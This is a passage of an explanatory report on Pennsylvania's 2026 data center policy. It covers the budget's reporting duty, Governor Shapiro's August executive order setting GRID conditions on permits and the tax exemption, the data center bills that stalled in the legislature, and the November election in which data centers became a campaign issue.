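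Leaving the exemption alone also cost little in the short term. The exemption cost $114.8 million in 2025–26, equal to about 0.2 percent of the new $50.8 billion budget, so the leaders could balance the budget without deciding whether to change it. The projected cost for 2030–31 is about 1 percent of a budget that size.

Companies kept using the exemption after the deal. In August, the state counted 14 existing or planned data center locations with active certificates. By the start of November, *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* (Liber, Ramm and colleagues, 2026) had mapped 16.

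### What became law

On 12 July, less than two weeks after the budget deadline, both chambers passed the package that Shapiro, Pittman and House majority leader Matt Bradford had negotiated in private. The reporting requirement was in the Fiscal Code bill, which sets out how state agencies are to carry out the budget. Mullins's own bill remained in a Senate committee.

According to LegiScan's *PA SB146* (2026), the legislation began as Senate Bill 146 in January 2025, in the committee on veterans affairs and emergency preparedness. The House Appropriations Committee amended it on 11 July 2026. The next day it passed the House 188–14 and the Senate 46–4, and Shapiro signed it as Act 21 of 2026. The vote counts don't measure support for data center reports, because the bill also covered subjects from pensions to cigarette sales.

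The new law applies to data centers with a peak demand above 10 MW. Each must report its energy and water use to DEP by 1 July every year, starting in 2027, or owe $10,000 for every day it fails to comply. The threshold covers most of the newly proposed data centers, but the first reports will be few. Data centers operating in the state at the start of 2026 totaled roughly 182 MW, so at most 18 of them could be above 10 MW.

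Pennsylvania Governor’s Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), which Shapiro signed in August, lists 12 items that each report must contain. Several would help residents and officials understand who uses a data center and where its resources come from:

- the parent company of the operator, or of a user that takes at least half the capacity
- natural gas use for each month
- the public water system that supplies the data center, and all agreements with it
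- any steps to reduce pollution or to reuse waste heat

At least one item in the order appears broader than the law. The enacted provision, as quoted by Utility Dive, covers what a data center has done to generate electricity, including the energy source. The order also calls for the number of megawatt-hours from each source. DEP might have trouble fining a company that withheld that number, since the law does not appear to require it.

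### How the duty compares with House Bill 2150

The main terms closely follow Mullins's bill:

| | House Bill 2150 | Enacted duty |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers covered | Peak demand of 10 MW or more | Peak demand above 10 MW |
| First report | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Energy | Total use by month and source; average hourly use during peak load | Total use by month and source; average hourly use during peak load |
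| Water | Total use, source, purpose and highest daily use | Total use, source, purpose and highest daily use |
| Forecast | Energy and water demand for the next year | Energy and water demand for the next year |
| Penalty | $10,000 a day | $10,000 a day |
| What DEP publishes | Yearly report on trends, environmental effects and recommendations, plus aggregated and anonymized data | Yearly report on combined energy and water trends, environmental effects and recommendations |

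Legislators kept most of what Mullins wanted companies to report under House Bill 2150, and the full fine. But Hanbidge called the enacted duty a "very limited portion" of the bill, and Quinn, the Sierra Club's legislative director in Pennsylvania, described it in *State Budget Analysis* (2026) as "very limited language based on HB 2150". Their complaint makes more sense as a criticism of the whole deal, since the House had passed eight other bills on data centers and large technology companies.

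Accounts differ on whether the public will see each company's report. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Here’s what’s in — and not in — Pennsylvania’s $50.8 billion state budget* (2026) said the reports would be publicly accessible, and Johnson (2026), in *Good and Bad News for Clean Water in Pennsylvania*, also said DEP would make them public. But the passage quoted by Utility Dive provides only for a DEP report on combined trends. If DEP releases the individual reports, residents will be able to check a nearby data center's water use. Mullins's House Bill 2150 would not have guaranteed that access, and the new law will have the same weakness if DEP releases only totals.

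### Demand forecasts and power lines

The same part of the Fiscal Code requires PJM to give the PUC information about its forecasts of electricity demand, and lets the PUC ask to see contracts that affect those forecasts. The state's consumer advocate and small business advocate can also review confidential contracts between utilities and data centers, according to Quinn.

A utility can overestimate demand if it counts projects that will never open, or if one developer asks about several sites for a single campus. If a developer that needs 300 MW applies to three utilities and all three count the project, their combined forecast will be 600 MW too high. At the July 2026 auction price of $325 per megawatt per day, buying that extra capacity would cost about $71 million a year.

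A memo from Senators Gene Yaw, a Republican, and Nick Miller, a Democrat, gave legislators reason to suspect that utilities were forecasting demand inconsistently. One Pennsylvania utility expected its demand to grow by more than 200 percent over nine years, while the next highest forecast was 11 percent. In May 2026 PPL reported 28,300 MW of data center projects at an advanced stage, up from 25,200 MW three months earlier. The May total was nearly four times the capacity the Pittsburgh Technology Council had counted in announcements statewide.

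Much of this oversight was older than the July deal. Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Burgos bill to increase electric load forecasting accountability included in Pa. budget* says legislators included House Bill 1924, on load forecasts, in the previous budget, in November 2025, though Utility Dive reported that it became part of the 2026–27 budget. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Electricity Load Forecast Accountability Annual Report* (2026) also traces the commission's role to the 2025 law. The title of the July law lists only two additions to the article on forecasts: the energy and water reports, and rules on transmission technology. Evergreen Action's *Pennsylvania Passes Budget, But Leaves Key Energy Affordability and Data Center Reforms* (2026) is therefore probably more accurate than Utility Dive in describing the forecast rules as an extension.

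Enforcement could also be harder against PJM, which answers to federal regulators, than against Pennsylvania's utilities.

Under the transmission rules, a company that wants to build or upgrade a line must first consider ways to get more capacity from the existing grid. One option is dynamic line rating, which adjusts how much power a line may carry according to the weather. Another is to replace the wires with ones that carry more. The requirement could slow the growth of transmission charges, whether data centers or other customers created the need for more capacity.

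Quinn wrote that the transmission rules were part of a trade for looser standards on plugging old oil and gas wells. The Fiscal Code, which requires data centers to report their energy use, also makes natural gas easier to produce by letting companies drill some deep wells within 330 feet of a lease boundary. Downard and colleagues noted that data center developers were looking to the state's natural gas for power.

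### What the deal left out

None of House Bill 1834's protections for other customers became law. Utilities could still ask the PUC to let them recover data center costs from households. The deal did not require data centers to pay deposits or exit fees, or to use less grid power during a shortage. It also omitted the bill's clean energy shares and payments for heating assistance. Klehr Harrison described another fund in the bill that would have paid for local energy projects and sent some of the money to host municipalities and counties.

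House Bill 1834 would have required utilities to submit every data center contract to the PUC for review. The nearest substitute, access to contracts under the forecast rules, is much weaker. The PUC can examine a contract to check how much demand a utility expects, but this gives it no new power to make the data center pay more.

The deal left out Joe Ciresi's House Bill 2359, a measure against nondisclosure agreements between local officials and developers that had passed the House 171–31. It also left out a bill to bar data centers from certain "opportunity zone" tax breaks. Jarrett Coleman's bill for 18-month local pauses was still in the Senate, which had adopted some of the chamber's suggested changes, including an exemption for projects with power purchase agreements.

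Katie Muth, the moratorium bill's sponsor, voted against the Fiscal Code partly because it had no noise limits and no minimum distance between data centers and homes. Swift reported that she also voted against the main budget bill, partly because the tax exemption survived.

### A step forward or a half-measure

Environmental groups welcomed the reports but also wanted limits on what data centers could do. Julia Krall, the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's Pennsylvania director, called reporting "a step in the right direction" in Johnson's statement. She argued that officials need monitoring to make informed decisions, and she also wanted rules on water use. Tom Schuster, director of the Sierra Club's Pennsylvania chapter, was more critical, telling Huangpu in *Lawmakers up transparency for data centers, leave $2B tax exemption untouched* that reporting requirements were "not a substitute for real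 policy".

Their judgment seems fair. A data center that reports using 2 million gallons of water a day meets the new requirement, even if neighbors' wells are failing. DEP can recommend changes in its yearly report, but legislators would have to pass them. The first data will arrive in July 2027, too late for the 2025–26 session.

Repealing the tax exemption would not have solved these problems either. Katie Blume of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania called repeal "the bare minimum" because it would do nothing to protect the environment or electricity customers. Repeal could have discouraged some projects by making equipment more expensive, but a company willing to pay the tax would have faced no new limits.

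Pittman defended the requirement as progress. "We believe transparency is important," he told Huangpu. He said Bradford had either forgotten the new reports or chosen to ignore them when he accused the Senate leader of having "no interest in moving data center regulation legislation". Pittman said Senate Republicans were open to further talks, but he did not commit to a fall vote.

Bradford's criticism was largely right about regulation, because the Senate had not voted on the House's cost, zoning, water or GRID bills. It was less convincing about the tax exemption, because the Senate had passed a repeal and the House, where Bradford was majority leader, had left it in committee. A spokesperson for Shapiro also blamed Senate Republicans for failing to act on GRID, but did not answer when Huangpu asked whether the administration hoped to pass it in the fall.

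## The governor's order of August 2026

The Senate left for the summer without voting on the bill that would have written GRID into law. On 18 August 2026 Governor Shapiro signed Executive Order 2026-05, which put much of GRID into effect without the legislature. A governor can't make law by executive order, but he can tell the agencies under him how to do their work. The order therefore relies mainly on DEP environmental permits and the sales tax exemption, both of which developers want from the state.

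Under the text of the order, a developer that rejects the GRID conditions can still get permits, though it will probably wait longer and will lose the tax exemption. Shapiro described the conditions more strongly, as "legally-binding requirements to operate here in the Commonwealth", according to Power Magazine's *Shapiro Sets Binding GRID Requirements in Pennsylvania, Targets Data Center Power Costs*.

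### From the first meeting to a permit

The permit rules cover data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW, which includes practically every significant project under discussion in the state, according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Data Center Executive Order Adds New Development and Permitting Requirements* (2026). A developer willing to accept GRID goes through these steps:

1. It describes the project to DEP and gives notice that it intends to meet the GRID Requirements, as the order renames the May standards.
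2. It meets with DEP, lists the permits it will need, and says when it received or expects local approval.
3. It signs a consent order and agreement, a contract that DEP can enforce like one of its own orders.
4. It files its permit applications, and DEP reviews each one as it arrives.
5. It proves that the project fits the municipality's comprehensive plan and has every local zoning and land development approval. Only then can DEP issue permits.

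The developer can seek local approval while DEP reviews its applications, but DEP's promised deadlines don't start until the developer proves it has that approval.

DEP released a 33-page template for the agreement on the day Shapiro signed the order. Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) explains that, besides meeting the GRID energy terms, the developer must offer its host municipality and county a community benefits agreement. The developer must also install at least three air-quality monitors with public readings and give up its right to challenge the agreement's terms.

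Accounts of the penalties differ widely. Morgan Lewis gives $25,000 to $100,000 a day for each megawatt of capacity if a developer breaks its main energy commitments, or $7.5 million to $30 million a day for a 300 MW campus. *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key to Parallel Local and*, by Bockis, Dixon and Witmer, gives the same range per day but does not multiply it by megawatts. Morgan Lewis is probably right, because it describes the clause in more detail. A penalty of $30 million a day could ruin a project, while $100,000 is about what a 300 MW campus would pay for capacity each day. DEP left the amounts open to negotiation with each developer.

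### If a developer refuses

| | Signs the agreement | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| DEP starts its review | When each application arrives | After all local approvals and any required water authorizations |
| DEP issues permits | One at a time, after local approval | Only after it has reviewed every application |
| State deadline guarantees | Apply after local approval | Do not apply |
| New power supply and clean energy | Required | Not required |
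| Sales tax exemption | Available | Not available |

If local approval takes 18 months and DEP's review takes 12, a developer that signs could have its permits after 18 months, while one that refuses would wait 30. PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*, a guide written with Fair Shake Environmental Legal Services, says data center companies lose millions of dollars in revenue each day they are not operating. Even at $1 million a day, the extra year would cost the developer that refuses $365 million, and it would also have to pay sales tax on its equipment. Many companies would find it cheaper to accept GRID.

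The delay matters much less to a developer that can't get electricity for several years anyway. Shapiro said many of the projects had no access to power and no agreement with a technology company, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* (2026). Such a speculative developer could hardly promise 300 MW of new supply, so it would probably refuse the agreement and wait. Waiting could still hurt it, because lenders often want to see key environmental permits before they finance a large project, as Bockis and colleagues point out. But it could keep applying for local approval meanwhile, and the township would still have to hold the hearings.

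Developers that refuse must hold any wastewater discharge authorization they need before DEP reviews their other applications. This rule may be impossible to follow as written, because DEP issues many of those authorizations itself and the order forbids it to issue any permit until it has reviewed all of a developer's applications. DEP will presumably apply the rule only to approvals from other bodies, such as the river basin commissions.

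### Projects already under way

The new procedure applies to permit applications submitted after 18 August. By then, DEP had received applications for 20 of the more than 100 proposed data centers. Five had every state permit they needed for their first phase, according to the governor's office (*Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply with Strict*, 2026). The order does not revoke those permits, and DEP can review earlier applications under the old procedure.

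A large campus needs several permits, though, and developers rarely apply for all of them at once. Bockis and colleagues explain that any further application falls under the order, so a company that already has some of its permits may still have to choose whether to accept GRID. The template offers such companies easier energy terms if, by 18 August, they had applied for a DEP permit and signed a binding contract for electric or transmission service. The contract requirement helps DEP tell projects with a real power supply from speculative ones.

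The order is less clear about power plants. It covers any application "in connection with a data center project", which could include a gas plant beside a campus. The gas industry publication Marcellus Drilling News read it that way in *Shapiro EO Slams Brakes on PA Data Centers, Gas Plants Too* (2026) and said Shapiro had "just destroyed" the state's AI data center industry. In September, Shapiro's deputy chief of staff gave a DEP advisory council a narrower reading. Robinson wrote in *Executive Order 2026-05 Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts* that the order "does not apply to related non-data center infrastructure". If DEP follows that reading, a developer could get permits for a gas plant while the data center it would serve is still waiting for local approval.

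### Fast-track permits and nondisclosure agreements

The order removes data centers of every size from the PA Permit Fast Track Program, which coordinates permits for large projects across state agencies. Two projects in western Pennsylvania lost their places the same day. In May, Shapiro had offered faster permits to developers that met GRID. Now developers that sign get roughly the same review as other kinds of projects, and those that don't face a slower process, which pressures them to sign. The order does not mention SPEED, a separate program that legislators enacted in 2024 to streamline permits.

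The order also bars agencies under the governor's jurisdiction, including DEP and the Department of Community and Economic Development, from signing nondisclosure agreements about data centers. Township supervisors and county commissioners can still sign such agreements, as DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania Executive Order establishes state compliance framework for data center development* (2026) and PennFuture note. Joe Ciresi's House bill would have stopped those local agreements. The order does not specify whether state agencies must cancel or publish agreements they have already signed.

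DEP created a public map of proposed data centers and their permits. Residents can use it to check whether a developer has applied to the state, but a project may not appear if its developer has only approached the township. Shapiro's office also added a web page where residents can send in concerns.

### Ways around the requirements

The simplest way to avoid GRID is to refuse it and accept the delay. Spotlight PA's *Shapiro's data center standards aim to raise the bar for developers* (2026) reported that "bad actors" could still get around the rules and that Shapiro was betting they wouldn't.

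A developer might also try to stay under the threshold by dividing a project. The order does not define a data center project or specify when DEP should count neighboring buildings together, so a company could present a 100 MW campus as four 25 MW data centers. Both House Bill 1834 and Katie Muth's moratorium bill guarded against this. DEP may be able to treat a divided campus as one project, but the order does not require it to.

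A developer that signs can still bargain over the terms. Robinson told the advisory council that the agreement had "some flexibility built in". That may be sensible, since a campus on an old steel site and one on farmland cause different problems. But PennFuture warned that it was unclear how closely DEP would follow the template or whether the public would see the signed agreements. Residents also could not sue the state to enforce the order, which expressly gives nobody that right.

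Local approval is a weaker barrier in some places. Many rural municipalities have no zoning, and Reed Smith's *Pennsylvania governor signs executive order imposing new requirements on data center development* says it is unclear how the order would work there. A developer might need little local approval beyond that of a land development plan. In towns with zoning, a developer could still obtain permission through a court by winning an exclusionary zoning case. The order doesn't say that DEP could then withhold its permits.

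### How far it replaces the cost bill

The order directs Mark Szybist, Shapiro's special counsel for energy affordability, to argue for new rules before the PUC. He is to ask that data centers pay all their connection costs and that utilities cut off data centers first in a shortage, unless those data centers have secured new capacity for their full demand. The order can't stop utilities from passing data center costs to other customers, as House Bill 1834 would have, because the PUC is independent of the governor.

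Szybist must also press the PUC on PJM's "reliability backstop", a one-time purchase of new power supply to fill the gap left by the July auction. Shapiro wants utilities to charge data centers for it and to keep the cost off other customers' bills even if a data center goes bankrupt. Stephen DeFrank, the PUC's chairman, endorsed the order at the signing, so Szybist could expect the commission to be receptive. But until it acts, a utility can still ask to spread the cost of connecting a developer that refused GRID across its customers' bills.

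The agreement goes further than the bill because it requires developers that sign to bring new capacity. How well it protects households therefore depends on which developers sign. If those that refuse add 1,000 MW of demand, PJM has to find that capacity, and everyone in the region pays the resulting price.

Unlike the bill, the order includes no payments for heating assistance. Patrick Cicero of the Pennsylvania Utility Law Project, who spoke in favor of the order at the signing, told WHYY he wanted the PUC to make data centers contribute to a fund for low-income customers.

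### How far it replaces a moratorium

*Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* (Aton and Marshall, 2026) reports that the order would effectively halt projects that local officials oppose. That is true, but developers already could not legally build without zoning approval. The order changes the sequence of approvals. According to PennFuture, developers can no longer get their state permits first and use them to pressure a township into approving the rest.

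Putting local officials first also has a disadvantage. If a developer refuses GRID, the township must decide before DEP has studied the project's effects on air and water. Small townships often can't afford their own experts and may approve a plan whose problems DEP would have found. Even when DEP reviews the applications in parallel, it may be ready to issue permits as soon as the township votes. Neighbors who object would then have to appeal the local approval and the state permits at once, as Feridun (2026) of the Better Path Coalition pointed out in a letter to Shapiro.

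The order gives municipalities no power to pause applications or ban data centers. If a township approves a campus, the project can go ahead once the developer meets the other requirements. Muth's bill would not have allowed this. K&L Gates thinks the order can work like a moratorium for a developer that refuses GRID, but that developer can end the wait by getting local approval and completing its applications. Shapiro's staff expected most developers to have difficulty qualifying, according to Axios' *Shapiro puts new guardrails on Pa. data centers* (2026).

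Shapiro called the order "the strictest guardrails in the nation". New York's pause restricts construction more, because it stops new permits for a year even where a town wants the project. But Pennsylvania's order covers smaller data centers and places greater demands on the companies that do build.

A law would also last longer, because a governor can amend or withdraw the order without a vote. Agreements developers had already signed would probably still bind them as contracts, but a new governor's DEP could offer later applicants easier terms.

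### Legal footing

Shapiro has a firm legal basis for changing programs that governors created by executive order. These include Fast Track, created in 2024, and the two programs that promise applicants a timely decision, created in 2012 and 2023. He can also bar his own agencies from signing certain documents.

Holding back permits for reasons outside environmental law is harder to justify. In April, the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection told residents in *DEP's Oversight of Data Center Development* (2026) that it held all projects "to the same environmental laws and standards". The order cites a section of the Municipalities Planning Code under which state agencies "shall consider and may rely upon" local plans and zoning when they review permit applications. The section is good support for denying a permit to a project that a township has rejected, but weaker support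 for refusing to open the application. It does not mention a developer's power supply or wages.

The state could answer that it denies nobody a permit for rejecting GRID. A developer that rejects GRID still eventually gets a review under the same environmental laws, and DEP has some freedom to decide which applications to handle first. This defense is weakest where a statute sets a deadline, as K&L Gates says one does for certain air quality permits. Bockis and colleagues ask whether DEP could lawfully deny an application it had never reviewed. DEP would probably struggle to defend such a denial, since it could not point to a fault in the application. The order also says it does not override any law, so DEP might have to review applications by their statutory deadlines whether or not the developer had local approval.

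The order also requires projects to match the municipality's comprehensive plan, which sets out how it hopes to grow. These plans are generally guides, not binding rules, and Reed Smith says it is unclear how the order fits with the code's treatment of them. A developer could comply with every zoning rule and still face a dispute over a general statement in the plan about preserving rural character.

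Reed Smith also raises a constitutional objection to the agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that a government asking for money or property in return for a land use permit must show that the demand is related and roughly proportionate to the project's effects. Payments to reduce a data center's noise would probably pass that test more easily than a broad contribution to local schools. The state's best reply is that the agreement is optional, but Shapiro weakened that argument by telling the public that the requirements weren't voluntary.

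The rule on the tax exemption looks most vulnerable to a legal challenge. In *New Shapiro order could face challenges* (Swift, 2026), former DEP secretary John Quigley questioned whether a governor could change a program the legislature had enacted. The Department of Revenue's new guidelines require every applicant to include a signed agreement, and the template for that agreement sets higher minimums for investment and jobs than the statute does. Unless DEP relaxed those terms, the Department of Revenue would have to reject a company that invested $100 million and met every condition in the statute. The law lets the department write forms and procedures, but a court could well decide that this power does not include raising the minimum investment.

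The state constitution might help Shapiro on the environmental parts of the order. Its Environmental Rights Amendment guarantees rights to clean air, pure water and the preservation of the environment's natural and scenic values. Helbing (2026), a law professor at Penn State, writes in *Data center projects in Pa. face stronger scrutiny after Shapiro’s executive order* that recent state Supreme Court decisions have strengthened the amendment, so obeying environmental statutes may not be enough. Bockis and colleagues instead question whether the state protects those rights when DEP waits for a township to decide first.

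Quigley noted that the order has a clause keeping the rest in force if a court strikes down one part. He called the clause unusual and thought officials might expect to lose on some points. No lawsuit against the order itself has surfaced. Developers that sign agree not to challenge the terms, so a suit would more likely come from a developer that refused to sign or a company denied the tax exemption.

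Neighbors of a proposed campus in Muncy Township, Lycoming County, have sued the state, arguing that parts of its planning code violate the state and federal constitutions, according to The Express' *Pa.’s Environmental Rights Amendment is the focus of a Lycoming County data* (2026). The order does not change that code, so a ruling for the neighbors could change local powers more than the order does.

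### Reactions

Food & Water Watch, which supports a moratorium, called the order "too little, too late" in a statement to Downard (2026). Megan McDonough, the group's state director, said Shapiro should "stop pretending the answer is to manage the damage". When a reporter asked Shapiro about a moratorium, he said he supported the requirements in his order, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026).

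Feridun and Karen Elias of No False Climate Solutions PA sent Shapiro several pages of questions, including whether anything in the order protected municipalities from developers' lawsuits. The order's text contains no such protection. At the signing, Shapiro had said he was a "hell no" on Brian O'Neill's proposal in Montgomery County and many others, so they also asked for his list of unacceptable projects. The order gives him no power to reject a particular project, and O'Neill's lawyers could cite the remark as evidence that the state had decided before reviewing an application.

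Groups that had worked for the House bills were more positive. The Sierra Club's *Gov. Shapiro Places Conditions on Data Center Permit Review* (2026) called the order "a major positive step" within the governor's authority and urged the Senate to pass the House's legislation. PennFuture also considered it progress but objected that protecting health and the environment should not depend on companies volunteering. Jay Costa, the Senate's Democratic leader, praised Shapiro for acting and said Senate Republicans had "abdicated their responsibility to protect ratepayers". The township supervisors' association welcomed the order's emphasis on local decisions.

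Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition warned against changing the rules "midstream" for companies that had already invested. The order partly meets that objection by sparing applications already filed and offering easier terms to projects with power contracts. It does less for a company that had bought land and designed a campus but not yet applied. Diorio added that the industry had supported 129,600 jobs in the state in 2024. The industry was still mostly small data centers then, so that figure is little help in estimating the effects of stricter rules for very large ones. Trent Cotney, a construction lawyer, told Construction Dive that he expected the order to slow some projects but did not see it as a ban.

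Joe Pittman, the Senate's Republican leader, accused Shapiro of trying to erase his earlier enthusiasm for AI. In *Responsible and Transparent Data Center Policies*, he defended the Senate's record by pointing to the budget's reporting requirement and the vote to repeal the tax exemption. He said the House had amended the repeal "into something unrecognizable". The main repeal bill had been in a House committee since June, so it is unclear which amendment he meant.

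Pittman also said that senators were preparing data center bills for the fall and were open to measures that would "allow for moratorium decisions to be made at the local level". Shapiro could not have given local governments that power by executive order, because doing so requires changing the planning code. Two bills already in the Senate, Paul Friel's and Jarrett Coleman's, would make that change, and Pittman largely controlled whether either came to a vote.

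## The end of the session and the November election, September to December 2026

In August, Joe Pittman, the Senate's Republican leader, said senators were preparing data center bills for the fall. Legislators returned to Harrisburg in late September and had nearly finished their work by 21 October without passing a data center bill. On 3 November voters gave Democrats control of the Senate, so Republicans will no longer decide which bills reach a vote there from January 2027.

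### The rally of 6 October

Four weeks before the election, opponents of data centers gathered in the capitol rotunda and called on legislators and Governor Shapiro to enact a moratorium. Both chambers were in session that day, but neither had seriously discussed a major data center bill since before the budget passed on 12 July, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Disgust, frustration, concern over data centers unleashed in Capitol* (2026).

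Karen Feridun of the Better Path Coalition was the lead organizer. Ten other groups joined as partners, including PSR Pennsylvania, Concerned Citizens of Montour County and the Delaware Riverkeeper Network. No attendance figure has surfaced, so it is unclear whether the crowd was larger than the roughly 180 people at the June rally.

The organizers' invitation, Better Path Coalition's *NO DATA CENTERS*, urged Pennsylvanians to come and stop data center development "NOW" and criticized "guardrails" for giving data centers a way to get built. It mentioned neither a three-year limit nor Katie Muth's moratorium bill. The April marchers had asked for a three-year moratorium, so at least some campaigners had moved from a temporary halt toward a permanent one.

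The speakers opposed data centers for different reasons. Stuart Day, a farmer from western Pennsylvania, called the construction an "economic colonization of rural America". Teofilo Reyes of Make the Road Pennsylvania, whose group had also joined the April march, objected to the federal government's use of Palantir's software in decisions about detaining people. Feridun said the industry was blurring the difference between the small data centers Pennsylvania already had and the hyperscale ones companies now proposed. Her complaint has some basis, since data centers operating at the start of the year averaged a few megawatts each.

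The organizers also asked supporters to sign a letter based on the state constitution's Environmental Rights Amendment. The letter argued that officials cannot protect the right to a clean environment if hyperscale data centers spread. The lawsuit over a proposed campus in Muncy Township may show to what extent courts will accept that argument.

Feridun used the rally to start a letter-writing campaign, with separate letters for groups such as artists, parents and health care workers. She said many people were angry because they saw no alternative among the candidates. "Sometimes I worry that people might stay home on Election Day," she told the Altoona Mirror (*Protesters demand legislative action on data centers*, 2026).

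### What happened to the bills

On 21 October legislators gave final approval to a ban on most student cellphones in schools. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Lawmakers approve school cell phone ban but punt on skill games* (2026) called this effectively the end of the session and listed data centers among the issues left unaddressed. *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) reached the same conclusion a day later. Legislators could still have voted until the session formally expired on 30 November, but no later vote on a data center bill has been found.

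None of the eight main bills became law. The committee dates for the first two come from FastDemocracy.

| Bill | What it would have done | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 1834 | Bar utilities from passing data center costs to other customers | Passed the House 104–95; in a Senate committee from 31 March |
| House Bill 2150 | Require yearly energy and water reports | Passed the House 133–68; in a Senate committee from 23 April. The July budget deal enacted most of its reporting terms |
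| House Bill 2151 | Create a model zoning ordinance | Passed the House 124–77; in a Senate committee |
| House Bill 2246 | Require notice to DEP before construction of data centers that use a lot of water | Passed the House 116–84; in a Senate committee |
| House Bill 2496 | Allow local pauses of up to 180 days | Passed the House 201–1 and a Senate committee unanimously; no vote by the full Senate |
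| House Bill 2650 | Limit the sales tax exemption to GRID-certified projects | Passed the House on 24 June; the Senate did not take it up |
| Senate Bill 1345 | Allow local pauses of up to 18 months | Cleared two Senate committees; no final Senate vote |
| Senate Bill 1359 | Halt hyperscale construction statewide for three years | In a Senate committee, which rejected its text as an amendment, 9–2 |

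Other bills stalled too. The legislature was on course to pass fewer individual bills than in any two-year session since at least 1973–74, according to a Spotlight PA analysis that Gonzalez (2026) republished in *As Pennsylvania's Legislature Wraps Up Its Session*. That count somewhat understates the legislature's output, because leaders increasingly pack unrelated measures into budget bills, as they did with the data center reports. But members of both parties agreed that the two chambers worked badly together, and in an election year neither party wanted to give the other a success.

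That explains the failure of some bills better than others. Nearly every House Republican had opposed the cost bill, so it would have struggled in a Republican Senate in any year. The 180-day pause had almost no opponents in either party but did not get a vote. Senate Republicans could have passed the 18-month version without handing Democrats a victory, since one of their members, Jarrett Coleman, had sponsored it. They had told voters they were open to local pauses, and they had about three weeks in the fall to pass a bill allowing them.

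Any sponsor who wants to try again must introduce a new bill in 2027. The House passed the reporting bill 12 weeks after it was introduced, but took more than six months to pass the more complicated cost bill. The next versions could move faster because much of the drafting is done.

### Data centers in the campaign

White reviewed ads, mail, websites and social media for *Data centers are 'redefining' midterm races across Pennsylvania* and found that by late August data centers had become an issue in at least 20 potentially competitive legislative races. By then developers had proposed more than 120 data centers in the state. Chris Borick, a political scientist and pollster, told White he didn't think he had ever seen an issue rise so quickly.

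In the race for governor, Stacy Garrity, the Republican state treasurer, called for a pause of less than three years on all data center development, though she had welcomed data centers at first. Her ads attacked Shapiro for speeding up permits for Amazon and claimed he had done so because developers gave to his campaign. The evidence for this was thin, since the donors her campaign named to White all gave often to politicians and had many other interests before the state.

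Shapiro was still vulnerable on the issue. In Quinnipiac's July poll, 24 percent of voters approved of his handling of data centers and 34 percent disapproved, although voters generally viewed him favorably. He acknowledged when he signed his August order that public feedback had shaped his views, and he called some developers "predatory" and "greedy".

#### The 24th Senate District

In southeastern Pennsylvania's 24th District, Republican senator Tracy Pennycuick and her Democratic challenger, Chris Thomas, each spent heavily on ads that accused the other of being beholden to developers (Huangpu (2026), in *2 PA Senate candidates fight to be the most anti-data-center*).

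A Republican campaign committee said "data center insiders" had bankrolled Thomas. It cited his financial disclosures, which showed that an engineering firm, Gilmore & Associates, had paid him as a consultant. The firm had advised on one of Amazon's proposals in Bucks County, but the disclosures didn't list what work Thomas did for the firm. His campaign manager said he had done temporary marketing and municipal work, years after the firm advised on the Amazon project.

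A progressive group's ad said Pennycuick had "stood with special interests" because she backed legislation to speed up data center permits. This charge was stronger because it concerned her legislative record, but backing faster permits doesn't show that developers had bought her support.

Both campaigns evidently thought that a link to developers would hurt their opponent with voters. But because both candidates were competing to sound tougher, the race could not show whether voters would have rejected someone who openly welcomed data centers.

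#### The 40th Senate District

The 40th District covers much of suburban Scranton and includes Archbald. Local opposition was large and well organized. The news site Capital & Main reported that a Facebook group against the Archbald projects had nearly 13,000 members, close to double the borough's population. In May a regional political group published a list of 14 "No Data Center" candidates, nine Democrats and five Republicans.

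Brian Wrightson, the Democratic challenger for the Senate seat, campaigned mainly on data centers. He owned a technology infrastructure company and had worked in information technology for 40 years, so opponents could not easily dismiss him as hostile to computers. He wanted a permanent statewide ban and told White that a moratorium would be only a beginning. He doubted that demand justified so much construction. As a former director of emergency services for the Red Cross, he also worried about how small towns would cope with a data center fire.

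His opponent, Rosemary Brown, was one of the Republicans most critical of data centers. She had cosponsored Muth's moratorium and forced the only committee vote on it. In a campaign video, she said she supported a halt "until we can make sure our voices and our communities are protected".

Wrightson attacked Brown over a $5,000 contribution from James Marzolino, a data center developer who had donated to politicians of both parties. Brown's campaign answered that Wrightson had taken money from trade unions that generally supported data centers, and $500 each from two people at companies that might advise developers. Neither set of donations is strong evidence of how the candidates would vote, given their public positions. Brown's larger weakness may have been that by 20 August she had not introduced the package of bills she announced in February, which included a state study of data centers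 and a ban on rezoning residential land for them.

### The result

Democrats won the Senate 26–24, overturning a 27–23 Republican majority. They expanded their House majority, and Shapiro easily defeated Garrity. Wrightson beat Brown, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Data center disgust played big role in state Senate flip* (2026).

By the day after the election, the Associated Press had called 111 House seats for Democrats and 88 for Republicans, with four undecided. Democrats had won 102 in 2024. In early December, the *Pennsylvania* page of the DLCC, the national committee that supports Democratic legislative candidates, listed 114 Democratic House seats. That number is possible, but the page's Republican totals leave seats in both chambers unaccounted for, so "at least 111" is the safer figure.

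The result gives Democrats a trifecta, control of the governorship and both chambers, when the new legislature meets in January. The party last had majorities in both chambers in 1993, according to The Express' *What will Pennsylvania Democrats do with a trifecta in Harrisburg?* (2026).

### How much data centers mattered

Wrightson told the Altoona Mirror, "I believe that data centers played as the biggest issue in northeastern Pennsylvania." Two other Democrats who unseated Republican senators, Mark Pinsley and Eileen Hartnett Albillar, said worries about data centers were among the top issues in their districts. The candidates had talked to thousands of voters, so their impressions are some evidence. But winners also have reason to credit the issue they campaigned on, because it makes the result look like a mandate.

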